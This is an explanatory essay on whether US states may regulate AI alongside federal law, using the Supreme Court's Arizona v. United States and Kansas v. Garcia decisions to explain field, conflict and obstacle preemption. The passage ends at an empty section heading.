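# Arizona v. United States and whether states may regulate AI alongside federal law

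## Who may regulate AI, and what preemption means

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the United States Constitution. Courts have long applied the doctrine to subjects as different as steamboats and drug labels. It has become important for artificial intelligence because the states have written most of the American law aimed specifically at AI, and the federal government objects to much of it. A dispute usually begins when a state passes an AI law and federal officials or a company say the state had no right to do so. A court has the last word, but many people need an answer well before that, such as a compliance officer deciding whether to file a report the state demands or a legislative aide wondering whether a bill is worth drafting.

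States are still passing AI laws. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 159 enacted in 2025 and another 109, across 29 states, in the first half of 2026. Many deal with fairly specific matters, such as companion chatbots or health insurers' use of AI. Some already bind businesses, including an Illinois law on AI in employment that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the compliance site AI Law Tracker. California, New York and Illinois have also enacted laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these three states' laws.

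Congress has passed no general AI statute, and in 2025 it twice declined to block state AI laws. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium almost unanimously, and lawmakers then left similar language out of the annual defense bill, according to JD Supra's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption*. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general was still asking Congress for a comprehensive framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI development* (2026). At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) noted that none of the past year's main federal moves against state AI laws was an act of Congress. They were the president's order, a set of White House recommendations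 for legislation, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission had only put out for comment. Congress could act fairly soon. Bills are pending, Democrats will hold both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard may follow.

The executive branch is challenging state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge these laws. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both went to court against Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but Colorado replaced the act in May 2026. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department took xAI's side again in August, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology (AI tools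 that make fake nude images of people). Because the Colorado dispute produced no ruling, anyone who judges a state AI law today has to reason mostly from cases about other subjects.

### The Supremacy Clause and the states' police powers

Americans are subject to both federal and state law, and the two sometimes conflict. Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow them even when state law conflicts. The Supreme Court applied this rule in an early case, *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824). New York had barred certain steam vessels from its waters even though they held federal licenses for the coasting trade, and the Court held that New York's legislation had to yield to the act of Congress that authorized the licenses.

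The Supremacy Clause gives federal law priority over conflicting state law, but only if Congress had the authority to pass the federal law. The Clause gives Congress no power over any particular subject.

States have a general power to govern, which the federal government lacks. Lawyers call this the police powers, and it includes protecting public health, safety and welfare. A state therefore needs no special permission to regulate how employers use AI in hiring or what a chatbot may tell a child. Anyone who argues that such a law is preempted has to identify the federal law that took away the state's power over all or part of the subject.

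People disagree, on AI as on other subjects, about whether a single national rule would be better. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, sets out the usual positions. Supporters of broad preemption point to the cost of complying with many overlapping regimes and to the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value experiments by individual states and think voters can hold a state government to account more easily than a distant federal one. Both sides have a point, but a court is supposed to determine what Congress intended, not choose between them. It looks first at the text of the federal statute, then at its structure and purpose.

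### Statutes, regulations and executive orders

The Supremacy Clause gives priority to "the Laws of the United States", and much of what federal officials sign is not a law in that sense. This matters for AI because nearly all federal activity so far has come from the executive branch.

Preemption ordinarily comes from a statute, which is an act that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes again over a veto.

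An agency regulation is a binding rule that a federal agency issues under a power that Congress has given it by statute. Regulations within that power can displace state law too, even when they only permit something that a state forbids. Justia's *Concurrent Federal and State Jurisdiction*, an annotated guide to the Constitution, gives an example from home lending. A federal agency had allowed savings and loan associations to use due-on-sale clauses, which let a lender demand the whole loan balance when the borrower sells the house. A state had largely prevented lenders from using them. Lenders could have obeyed both governments by leaving the clause out, but the Supreme Court ruled against the state because its law took away a flexibility that the agency had given lenders.

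An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It may carry legal force where the Constitution or a statute gives the president power over the matter, but the president cannot create that power by signing an order. According to IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI*, the December 2025 order, unlike a statute, neither invalidates state laws nor makes them easier to challenge. In *President Trump Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn similarly thought the agencies unlikely to find a legal basis for broad preemption and told businesses to plan on continuing to comply with state AI laws. This advice deserves some weight because the firm's business clients would presumably have preferred the opposite answer.

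An executive order can still harm a state. The president can use one to send federal lawyers to court, steer federal money away from states, or have an agency start work on a regulation. But the lawyers must base their case on a federal law other than the order itself.

### The forms of preemption

Congress can displace state law expressly or by implication. Express preemption is written into the text of a federal statute or regulation. For example, Congress barred the states from taxing the carriage of air passengers or the gross receipts from it. One state kept collecting a tax from airlines that it called a personal property tax but calculated from each airline's gross income. The Supreme Court looked at the tax's effect rather than its name and held that the federal ban covered it. Even when preemption is express, then, someone has to determine what the state law does and whether the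 federal wording covers it.

Field preemption is one of the two main forms of implied preemption. It applies when courts infer that Congress has reserved a whole subject to the federal government. They may infer this from federal regulation so thorough that it leaves no room for state law, or from a federal interest so dominant that it excludes state law. For example, a city once prohibited jets from taking off from its airport between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. (for these purposes a city's rules count as state law). No federal law expressly forbade such a curfew, but a closely divided Supreme Court struck it down on the ground that federal regulation of aircraft noise was pervasive enough to occupy the field. Once Congress has occupied a field, a state rule is invalid even if it matches the federal rule exactly.

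Conflict preemption is narrower. It removes a state rule that clashes with federal law and leaves the rest of the subject to the states. One kind of clash is impossibility, where nobody can obey both rules. For example, federal law required makers of generic drugs to use the same label as the brand-name product, while state law, through injured patients' suits for damages, required adequate warnings. A generic manufacturer could not strengthen its label to satisfy state law without departing from the brand's label, so the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced the state duty. "Impossible" has a looser meaning here than in ordinary speech. As Adkins and colleagues note, the Court has found impossibility even where a company could have asked the federal government for permission to comply with state law, or could have stopped selling the product.

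The other form of conflict is obstacle preemption, in which people can obey both rules but the state rule frustrates what Congress set out to do. The standard example is a state-law suit against Honda over a car with no front-seat airbag. A federal safety standard had deliberately let car makers choose among several kinds of passive restraint. Honda could have complied with both federal and state law by installing an airbag, but the Court found preemption because a state duty to install airbags would have eliminated the choice that federal regulators meant to preserve.

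The federal statute in the airbag case contained an express preemption clause. The Court decided that the clause did not cover the suit, but it still found an implied conflict with federal law. A state law that falls outside a preemption clause can therefore still be preempted.

### The presumption against preemption

In many cases, courts begin with a presumption against preemption, which favors the state. They assume that federal law does not displace the states' historic police powers "unless that was the clear and manifest purpose of Congress", a phrase from a 1947 decision about grain warehouses. A state defending an AI law on child safety or consumer fraud would rely on the presumption because states have long regulated those subjects.

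The weight of the presumption is less certain. The Supreme Court has called it a cornerstone of preemption law but has also decided several cases without mentioning it, including the generic-drug and airbag decisions. In 2016 the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply where Congress has written an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have treated that suggestion as the rule, while one still applies the presumption in areas that states have historically regulated. In a 2000 decision on oil tankers, the Court refused to start from the presumption because the federal government had long regulated maritime commerce, though it seemed to retreat from that reasoning nine years later. It would be unwise to base a judgment about a state AI law on the presumption alone. It probably helps most where the federal text is silent or open to two readings.

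### Why an immigration case from 2012

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona et al. v. United States* (2012) concerns S.B. 1070, a 2010 state immigration law, but the Court's method is also useful for thinking about state AI laws. The federal government challenged four provisions of the statute, and the Court examined each one separately. It applied both kinds of implied preemption, striking down one provision because Congress had occupied the field and two because they were obstacles to the federal scheme. It allowed the fourth to take effect for the time being. State AI laws also tend to combine several duties, and preemption of one need not mean preemption of the others.

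The results in *Arizona* do not carry over to AI as readily. Federal power over immigration rests partly on the Constitution's grant of authority over naturalization and partly on the conduct of foreign relations, and the Court relied on both. Most state AI laws, by contrast, regulate businesses and consumers inside the state. A lawyer who cites *Arizona* against such a law has to identify a federal interest comparable to foreign relations and a federal statute comparable to the immigration code.

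Nor does the method work like a formula. Justice Black, in the 1941 alien-registration case on which much of *Arizona* rests, warned that there could be "no one crystal clear distinctly marked formula" for these disputes. Justia also quotes an observer who thought that judges' views of whether a state law is desirable influence the outcome more than the official tests do. That may well be true of the close cases. But a fixed order of questions still disposes of the easy ones and shows where the real disagreement lies in the others:

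1. **Is there a federal law?** The challenger must name a statute, or a regulation within an agency's power. If there is none, the preemption claim fails, although the state law may still face other constitutional objections, such as one based on free speech.
2. **What did Congress write about state law?** This means reading any express preemption clause together with any savings clause, a provision that preserves named kinds of state law.
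3. **Has Congress occupied the field?** Much depends on how broadly one describes the field. "Aircraft noise" is a much smaller subject than "aviation", and "AI" may be too large to be one field at all.
4. **Is there a conflict?** Impossibility comes first because it is usually easier to check. An obstacle claim requires a view of what Congress was trying to achieve, which leaves more room for argument.
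5. **Is the suit timely?** Many of these cases are pre-enforcement challenges, lawsuits against a law brought before anyone has been penalised under it. Arizona's fourth provision survived largely because the state's own courts had not yet had a chance to interpret it.

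## What the Court decided about Arizona's four provisions

Arizona enacted S.B. 1070 on 23 April 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *State Efforts to Deter Unauthorized Aliens* (2011) quotes the act's stated policy as "attrition through enforcement", which meant enforcing immigration law so steadily that people living in the state unlawfully would leave and others would not come. According to Manuel and Garcia's 2012 report for Congress, also titled *Arizona v. United States*, the first version required police to look into the immigration status of anyone with whom they had "lawful contact" and whom they suspected of being in the country unlawfully. The legislature soon amended the act to limit this duty to people whom the police had stopped, detained or arrested for a state or local offense.

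The federal government sued before the act took effect and asked a federal trial court to block all of it. Judge Bolton blocked only four provisions, using a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds a law back while the lawsuit continues. The Harvard Law Review's *State Immigration Enforcement* (2012) recounts that the act had a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a statute in force when a court strikes down part of it, and that Bolton thought this obliged her to review each provision separately. The federal appeals court agreed with her, unanimously on two of the four provisions and by 2–1 on the others. The Supreme Court heard the case in April 2012 and decided it on 25 June.

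Justice Kagan did not take part, so eight justices decided the case. Justice Kennedy wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Ginsburg, Breyer and Sotomayor. Justices Scalia and Thomas would have upheld all four provisions, while Justice Alito agreed with the majority on Sections 2(B) and 3. The votes were 6–2 against Section 3, 5–3 against Section 5(C), 5–3 against Section 6, and 8–0 in favor of letting Section 2(B) take effect. Manuel and Garcia point out that the justices considered only a facial challenge, which attacks a law as written, before anyone has seen how officials apply it. The justices did not consider whether the act would lead to racial profiling, a complaint that other plaintiffs had raised in a separate suit.

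Kennedy's opinion took Arizona's problem seriously. It cites an estimate that unauthorized immigrants made up almost six percent of the state's population, and describes highway signs 30 miles south of Phoenix that warned travelers of armed smugglers. But it begins with several pages on federal power, mainly arguing that a foreign country worried about its citizens in the United States must be able to deal with one government rather than fifty. *Plenary Power Preemption*, a law review essay by Abrams, argues that these pages mattered more than the Court admitted, and that national sovereignty weighed heavily in the federal government's favor although the opinion never clearly connects it to the holdings. For each provision, it therefore matters how much of the reasoning depends on foreign relations.

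### Section 3 and the registration of noncitizens

Federal law requires noncitizens who stay longer than 30 days to register with the federal government. They must give their fingerprints, report any change of address and carry proof of registration. Failing to carry the papers or willfully failing to register is a federal crime. Section 3 made the same failures a state misdemeanor and defined the offense by referring to the two federal provisions. Arizona argued that a state law with the same aim and standards as federal law could not interfere with it, an argument lawyers called the mirror-image theory.

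The Court rejected it, relying mainly on its 1941 alien-registration decision, *Hines v. Davidowitz*. A 1939 Pennsylvania law made adult noncitizens register every year, pay a dollar, carry an identification card at all times and show it to any police officer who asked. They also needed the card to register a car or get a driving license. Congress passed a registration act in 1940, while Pennsylvania's appeal was pending. The federal act required noncitizens aged 14 and over to register once and be fingerprinted. It kept the records secret and did not require anyone to carry a card. It punished only willful failure to register, but with up to six months in prison, compared with 60 days under Pennsylvania's law.

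The Court in *Hines* held that Pennsylvania could not enforce its law, even though a noncitizen could have obeyed both laws by registering twice. Justice Black, writing for the majority, gave two main reasons. First, mistreatment of foreign nationals, real or imagined, can lead to serious disputes between countries and sometimes to war, so rules that single them out concern the whole nation. Second, members of Congress had objected for years to bills that would have made noncitizens carry cards and answer to the police. The 1940 federal act left out many of the provisions they had attacked, but Pennsylvania's law included some of them. Black concluded that where Congress has enacted a complete scheme of this kind, states may not "conflict or interfere with, curtail or complement, the federal law".

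Arizona ran into trouble for trying to complement federal law. If Congress chose a certain amount of regulation and no more, a state upsets that choice by adding to it, even with a rule that supports the federal one, just as it would by taking something away.

*Hines*, however, can be read as a decision about either field preemption or obstacle preemption, because it also contains the standard wording of the obstacle test, under which a state law is preempted if it stands in the way of "the full purposes and objectives of Congress". The 2012 majority read it as a field case. Alito found it somewhat ambiguous but thought that the 1941 Court had largely used the language of field preemption.

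Three justices dissented in 1941, and their objection still applies to any claim about an occupied field. Justice Stone wrote that every act of Congress "occupies some field", so a court must determine the limits of that field before it can find that a state has entered it. About nineteen states had registration laws or ordinances at the time, and neither the federal act nor the debates on it mentioned displacing them. Stone thought that registering with both governments was no more inconsistent than filing both federal and state income tax returns.

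In one respect the federal government had a harder case in 2012 than in 1941. Congress had by then required noncitizens to carry proof of registration, so Section 3 imposed no duty that Congress had left out. The Supreme Court held that this made no difference, because federal law still provided a full set of standards for registration, including the punishments, and Congress had therefore occupied the field. In an occupied field, "even complementary state regulation is impermissible".

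Kennedy also explained that even a state rule matching the federal one could do harm. If Section 3 were valid, Arizona could prosecute people whom federal officials had decided not to prosecute, perhaps because a prosecution would frustrate federal policy. Every other state could do the same, and the federal government would lose control over the enforcement of its own rules. The penalties also differed. Federal law allowed a fine, imprisonment or probation for failing to carry the papers, while Arizona ruled out probation and pardons. Kennedy used these conflicts to show why field preemption exists, but the holding does not depend on them. Section 3 would presumably have been preempted even if Arizona had copied the federal penalties exactly.

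Scalia saw nothing unusual in a state making a violation of federal law a violation of its own law too. Selling illegal drugs is ordinarily a crime under both, and no one doubts that the state penalty may exceed the federal one. He read *Hines* as prohibiting only additional registration requirements, and Section 3 had none. Arizona also had its own reasons for wanting people to register, such as enforcing its rule against paying unemployment benefits to people in the country unlawfully. Thomas added that a full set of federal standards shows only that Congress meant the scheme to be able to work on its own. Alito voted with the majority on Section 3 because *Hines* forbade "additional or auxiliary regulations" and an additional penalty seemed to qualify.

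Thomas's reasoning has merit, because Congress regulates many subjects thoroughly while leaving the states a role. A thorough federal scheme is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that Congress meant to exclude the states. In *Hines*, foreign relations provided much of the additional evidence. A court would need other evidence in its place to find that Congress had occupied a purely domestic field.

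The Court's field preemption holding on Section 3 was also narrow, covering alien registration but not immigration as a whole. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption and State Authority* (2025) quotes a federal appeals judge, dissenting in a 2024 case, who observed that the Supreme Court has never extended field preemption to any other part of the immigration laws.

### Section 5(C) and unauthorized work

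Section 5(C) made it a state crime for a noncitizen without work authorization to apply for a job, solicit work in a public place or perform work. The maximum penalty was a $2,500 fine and six months in jail. Federal law had no equivalent crime, so Section 5(C) raised a different issue from Section 3.

States once had a good deal of freedom to regulate the employment of unauthorized immigrants. In *De Canas v. Bica* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against knowingly employing people not entitled to live in the country if hiring them would hurt lawful resident workers. The Court reasoned that states have traditionally regulated employment and that the federal government had shown only a "peripheral concern" with such hiring. Kennedy, Scalia and Alito all discussed Section 5(C) in light of *De Canas*, and Scalia thought the section would undoubtedly have been lawful in 1976.

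Congress then passed the Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986, which prohibits employers from knowingly hiring unauthorized workers, requires them to check every new employee's papers, and enforces these duties with civil and criminal penalties. People who work without authorization may lose the chance of permanent residence and may be removed from the country, but Congress did not make the work itself a crime. They commit a crime only if they get the job by fraud.

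The majority had to show that Congress had left out a criminal penalty on purpose. It relied on three pieces of evidence. A commission that Congress had set up to study immigration policy had called such penalties "unnecessary and unworkable". While drafting the act, Congress had debated and rejected proposals to make unauthorized work a crime. The act also bars the government from using the information workers give about their status in prosecutions other than those for fraud, perjury and related offenses. This last piece of evidence is probably the strongest, because it is in the statute itself, while the other two come from the legislative history.

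The Supreme Court concluded from this that Section 5(C) was an obstacle to the federal scheme. Arizona and Congress both wanted to discourage unlawful employment, but they disagreed about the method, and a conflict over method can disrupt a federal scheme as much as a conflict over goals. The Court quoted an earlier case in which an inference of preemption comes "not from federal inaction alone, but from inaction joined with action". Here, Congress had built a comprehensive system and deliberately left one part of it without criminal penalties. The same inference is unavailable for general AI regulation, where Congress has passed nothing.

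The 1986 act also has an express preemption clause, which bars states from imposing civil or criminal penalties on employers of unauthorized workers, except "through licensing and similar laws". (A year before *Arizona*, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting*, the Court had upheld another Arizona law under the licensing exception.) Because the clause does not mention sanctions on the workers, Arizona's defenders could argue that Congress had considered state penalties, listed the ones it wanted to displace, and left the rest alone.

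Kennedy answered that, under the airbag case against Honda, a state law outside an express preemption clause can still conflict with the rest of the federal statute. The clause also does not place a "special burden" on someone who argues for such a conflict. Both points apply to federal statutes outside immigration.

The dissenters disputed the majority's inference from Congress's choice not to punish workers criminally. Scalia accepted that the choice was deliberate, but said that this "is not the same as a deliberate choice to prohibit the States" from punishing them. Congress may have rejected a federal penalty because it wanted no penalty at all, or because it wanted to leave the matter to the states. Scalia thought the rejection of the bills most likely meant nothing. He considered the express preemption clause better evidence, and it covered only those who employ, recruit or refer workers.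 He also complained that the majority had applied field preemption without calling it that, since the idea that Congress intentionally left part of a subject unregulated is a claim about the whole subject.

Alito's position was more moderate and in some ways harder to answer. He agreed that an express clause does not rule out an implied conflict, but regarded the clause as evidence of what Congress intended. He found both the majority's inference and the opposite one plausible. He therefore thought the presumption against preemption should have decided the matter in Arizona's favor, because employment is a traditional state concern and Congress had not clearly displaced the states. Every federal scheme leaves some things undone, and Alito warned that if such omissions were enough to displace state law, the states would be left with "tiny islands in a sea of federal power".

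Kennedy recited the presumption against preemption near the start of the opinion but did not return to it when discussing Section 5(C). The two sides agreed on most of the facts about the 1986 act but differed over how clear the evidence of Congress's purpose had to be. A court that gave the drafting history less weight could have upheld the provision. But this part of the majority opinion rests on the text, structure and history of one statute, with no argument from foreign relations, so it is easier to apply to another subject than the Section 3 holding.

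### Section 6 and arrests without a warrant

Section 6 allowed Arizona officers to arrest a person without a warrant if they had probable cause to believe the person had committed an offense that made him or her removable from the United States. Removal, the legal term for deportation, is a civil process, and it is generally not a crime for a removable person to remain in the country.

Section 6 gave Arizona's police more power to arrest people for being removable than Congress had given to trained federal immigration officers. Under federal law, the removal process usually starts with a notice to appear at a hearing, which does not authorize an arrest. The attorney general may issue a warrant, and federal officers trained in immigration law carry it out. Without a warrant, these officers may arrest someone for being in the country unlawfully only if the person is likely to escape before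 they can get one. Section 6 let Arizona's police make arrests without a warrant whether or not the person was likely to escape.

Congress had also specified when state officers may do this work. The main route is a written agreement with the attorney general, under which the officers receive training and federal supervision, but there are a few others, such as during a mass arrival of migrants by sea. Section 6 allowed arrests outside these limits. Kennedy held that it was an obstacle to the federal system because it let Arizona decide by itself whom to detain for being removable. Arizona might, for example, arrest a veteran or a college student whom federal officials had decided to leave alone. Removing someone may also affect relations with the country that receives the person, and the Court wanted such decisions "made with one voice".

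Arizona relied on a federal statute that permits state officers to "cooperate" in identifying, apprehending and detaining people who are in the country unlawfully, even without a written agreement. The majority admitted that the word was somewhat ambiguous but thought it could not cover an arrest that no federal official had requested or approved. The dissenters read it more broadly. Alito wrote that "[u]nsolicited aid is not necessarily uncooperative," and Scalia saw no reason why a state officer could not arrest a removable person, call the federal authorities and follow their lead.

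Alito also relied on another part of the immigration statute, in which Congress ordered the executive branch to take into custody people who are removable because of certain crimes. He argued that an Arizona officer who arrested one of them would be helping to carry out that order. He thought that Section 6 added little to the powers state police already had, and that it would matter mostly in rare cases, such as when a person had already served the sentence for a removable offense. Because this was a facial challenge, he thought the federal government had to show that Section 6 had no valid application, and he did not think it had done so.

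This weakens the worry about harassment, at least for people whom federal officers must detain anyway. It is a weaker answer to the majority's argument from the structure of the federal statute. Congress had set conditions on state officers who do immigration work, including training and supervision, and Section 6 let them arrest anyone it covered without meeting those conditions.

Scalia's main complaint was broader. Ten days before the decision, the administration had announced that it would defer removal for many people who had come to the country as children. The announcement was not part of the case, but Scalia cited it as proof that federal priorities were about more than scarce resources, and asked whether the states were now at the mercy of a president who declined to enforce the law. The majority's answer has to be that the discretion at issue in Section 6 came from Congress. The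 immigration statutes let federal officials decide whether to pursue removal, and Arizona had taken part of that decision away from them. Without those statutes, the president's preference for lenient enforcement would have been a much weaker basis for the preemption claim.

### Section 2(B) and immigration status checks

Section 2(B) was the most controversial of the four provisions and the only one the Court left in place. It applied when the police had already stopped, detained or arrested someone on other grounds. If they reasonably suspected that the person was in the country unlawfully, they had to make a reasonable attempt to find out, normally by contacting Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that keeps the records. They also had to determine the immigration status of anyone they arrested before release. A valid Arizona driver's license created a presumption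 of lawful presence, and officers could not consider race or national origin except to the extent the federal and state constitutions allowed.

The federal government objected to Arizona requiring its officers to ask ICE about a person's immigration status, though it did not dispute that they may ask. It argued that the requirement kept officers from taking federal priorities into account, because they would have to call even about someone the federal government would be unlikely to remove, such as an elderly veteran with long ties to the community.

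The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had encouraged this kind of contact. Federal statutes let state officers communicate with the federal government about a person's status without a formal agreement, and they require ICE to answer. One statute bars anyone from restricting a state's exchange of such information with the agency. ICE's support center runs around the clock and answered more than a million requests in 2009. As Alito observed, the federal government also remains free to decide what to do about a person once it has confirmed the person's status, and Congress gave it that decision.

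Alito went further and rejected the government's premise that a state law could be preempted because it conflicted with an agency's current enforcement priorities. He wrote that priorities "are not law" and that no decision of the Court had recognized that "mere policy can have pre-emptive force". Priorities also change from one administration to the next, and Alito asked whether a state law preempted under one set of priorities would become valid again under another. No other justice joined this opinion, so it does not bind lower courts. It is consistent with the majority's approach, however, since Kennedy looked to what Congress had enacted and found nothing there against routine inquiries. States defending their AI laws against objections from the executive branch will probably quote the passage.

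The other worry was that officers might keep people in custody just to wait for an answer from ICE. The Court said that this would raise constitutional concerns and disrupt the federal scheme, for much the same reason as the arrests under Section 6. But it was not clear that Section 2(B) required this. Kennedy gave the example of a person without identification who is stopped in Tucson for jaywalking. A state court might well hold that prolonging the stop for an immigration check would not be "reasonable" and that the provision therefore did not require it. If a person was under arrest for drunk driving, a court might read the provision as requiring officers to start a check, but not to hold the person until it was complete.

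No state court had yet interpreted Section 2(B), because the federal government had sued before it took effect. The justices declined to assume that Arizona's courts would interpret it in a way that conflicted with federal law. If officers checked immigration status only during an otherwise lawful detention, or after releasing the person, the provision would probably survive. The Court expressly allowed later challenges to the law as Arizona applied it, and opponents kept litigating.

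*State Immigration Enforcement* criticizes the majority for treating Section 6 and Section 2(B) inconsistently. Both told Arizona's police how to deal with people they believed to be removable, yet the Court imagined officers harassing a veteran or a student under Section 6 and refused to assume that they would behave badly under Section 2(B). The criticism has some force, particularly because Arizona might have confined Section 6 through guidelines, as Alito suggested. But Section 6 openly authorized arrests that did not meet the conditions in the federal statute, while whether Section 2(B) conflicted with federal law depended on how long officers would actually hold people. A legislature that wants its law to survive an early lawsuit would do well to write the limits into the text, as Arizona did for Section 2(B).

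### Justice Thomas's objection to obstacle preemption

Thomas, like Scalia, would have upheld all four provisions, but his argument was shorter. He compared the ordinary meaning of each provision with that of the federal statutes and found no conflict, because nothing in the federal text prohibited states from requiring status checks, authorizing arrests, or punishing failures to register and unauthorized workers.

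The majority found obstacles by asking what Congress was trying to achieve, an inquiry Thomas regarded as unconstitutional. In his view, the Supremacy Clause gives priority to laws that Congress has enacted, not to purposes that judges attribute to Congress. A court that looks for "purposes and objectives" can speculate well beyond the statute and may strike down a state law because it is in tension with a goal Congress never voted on. Thomas was also reluctant to accept field preemption without statutory language that expressly requires it.

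Section 5(C) shows why the objection should be taken seriously. The majority could not point to a sentence in the 1986 act that prohibited state penalties on workers, and it had to rely partly on a commission's report and on bills that never passed. But Congress cannot list every state law that might defeat a statute, and anyone who looks only for contradictory wording will miss a state law that makes a federal scheme unworkable without contradicting its text.

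No other justice joined Thomas. Scalia quoted the obstacle test in discussing Section 2(B) without objecting to it, and Alito disagreed mainly about how much evidence it requires. Obstacle preemption therefore remained the law after *Arizona*. The Court relied on it to strike down Sections 5(C) and 6, and would have needed another reason to do so if it had adopted Thomas's view.

### The four provisions compared

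Section 3 followed federal law more closely than Sections 5(C) and 6 did, but it drew the most votes against it. Copying the federal rule gives a state no protection in an occupied field, where states may not regulate at all, though a legislative drafter worried about preemption may well copy it to be safe. A close copy makes it plain that the state is regulating the same thing as Congress. Manuel and Garcia likewise thought that mirroring federal immigration law would not be enough to save a state's criminal penalties.

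Copying federal law can still help a state law survive preemption outside an occupied field. The Arizona hiring law in *Whiting* survived partly because it closely followed the federal definitions, and in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) the Court refused to treat mere overlap between state and federal law as a conflict. A match between a state rule and a federal one can therefore count in the state's favor only if Congress left the states room to regulate that subject.

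| Provision | Relation to federal law | Test | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3: failing to register or carry papers | Same duties, different penalties | Field preemption | Fell, 6–2 | Congress had occupied alien registration and left no room even for matching state rules |
| Section 5(C): unauthorized work | A state crime with no federal counterpart | Obstacle preemption | Fell, 5–3 | Congress had chosen to punish employers and not to make the work itself a crime |
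| Section 6: arrests without a warrant | Wider arrest power than federal officers have | Obstacle preemption | Fell, 5–3 | Arizona bypassed federal discretion over removal and the conditions on state help |
| Section 2(B): status checks | Compulsory use of a channel that Congress had opened to the states | Obstacle preemption | Survived for the time being, 8–0 | Congress had encouraged information sharing, and no state court had yet interpreted the provision |

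## What later decisions have left of Arizona

The Supreme Court has not overruled *Arizona*, but by June 2026 only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Sotomayor remained on the Court from the five-justice majority of 2012. Some of the newer justices distrust preemption that Congress has not written into a statute. The first sign of how this affects *Arizona* came in another immigration case, about the same 1986 act that had preempted Section 5(C).

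### Kansas v. Garcia and the borrowed Social Security numbers

In *Kansas v. Garcia*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 2020, three men who were not authorized to work in the United States had used other people's Social Security numbers to get jobs. New employees declare on a federal form, the I-9, that they may work in the country. They usually also fill in income tax withholding forms, the federal W-4 and, in Kansas, the K-4. The men put the false numbers on both their I-9s and their tax forms. According to the opinion on FindLaw, one of them admitted buying his number from someone he met in a park. The rightful holder of another number told the authorities that income she never earned was reported under it.

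Kansas charged the men under its laws against identity theft and false documents, which apply to citizens and noncitizens alike. The 1986 act restricts the use of the I-9, and of "any information contained in" it, to enforcing immigration law and a few other federal statutes. Kansas therefore dropped the charges based on the I-9s and relied on the tax forms. The Kansas Supreme Court reversed the convictions, reasoning that the state could not use the false numbers because they also appeared on the I-9s.

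The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading of the act. Justice Alito pointed out that the same information can be in many places at once. If a man named Jim Smith wrote his name on an I-9 and later robbed a bank, the Kansas court's reading would seem to bar prosecutors from using his name in the indictment. The justices divided 5–4 on implied preemption, with Roberts, Thomas, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh joining Alito's opinion in favor of Kansas.

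On field preemption, Alito first asked which field Congress had supposedly occupied. The men's main answer was fraud on the federal system for verifying that employees may work. But the tax forms are not part of that system, because nobody uses them to show that a worker is authorized. The men also proposed wider fields, such as employment verification as a whole. Alito thought these plainly too wide, since the 1986 act does not stop a public school from asking an applicant for a genuine teaching certificate. The Section 3 holding did not help the men either, because Congress had created a single comprehensive system for registering noncitizens but nothing similar for the information that states may require from employees.

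The men's obstacle argument relied on Section 5(C). Alito answered that Section 5(C) punished unauthorized work, which Congress had decided not to make a crime, whereas putting false information on a W-4 is a federal crime. Kansas was punishing conduct that Congress also punished, and Alito wrote that such an overlap "does not even begin to make a case for conflict preemption". States have always done most of the criminal law enforcement in the country, and many offenses are now crimes under both state and federal law.

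The men also argued that federal prosecutors alone should decide whether to bring such cases, partly because they might want a worker's cooperation in a bigger investigation. Alito, writing for the Court, replied that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers". He had made much the same point in *Arizona*, in an opinion no other justice joined.

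That statement is in some tension with Kennedy's concern in *Arizona* for federal officials' discretion. SCOTUSblog's *Divided court permits state identity-theft prosecution of noncitizens in the employment process* suggested that *Garcia* appeared to reject or limit *Arizona*'s reliance on enforcement priorities. "Limit" seems the better word, because the discretion that Arizona's police took over under Section 6 came from the immigration statutes, and *Garcia* did not disturb discretion granted by statute. The facts also made the point easy to accept, since federal authorities were involved in all three cases and the federal government supported Kansas in the Supreme Court.

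Justice Breyer dissented on implied preemption, joined by Ginsburg, Sotomayor and Kagan. He thought Congress had occupied the narrow field of policing fraud committed to show federal work authorization. The act bars states from using the I-9 for that purpose, and the bar would mean little if a state could write its own form with the same questions and prosecute people for lying on it. Breyer would have allowed a prosecution for using a false number to pay less tax, but Kansas had prosecuted the men for using one to get a job. He called the result a "colossal loophole", because anyone hiding their status from an employer will put the same false number on every form.

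Breyer was probably right about the practical effect, since new employees generally complete the forms at about the same time. But the decision shows that a state law has a better chance of surviving preemption if it applies to everyone and addresses a separate harm, in this case false tax records and misuse of another person's identity. Simms, in the law review note *Kansas v. Garcia*, sees the case as restoring the states' historic police powers in traditional areas of criminal law. A state defending a new kind of civil regulation could rely less on that tradition.

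### Virginia Uranium and the purposes Congress did not enact

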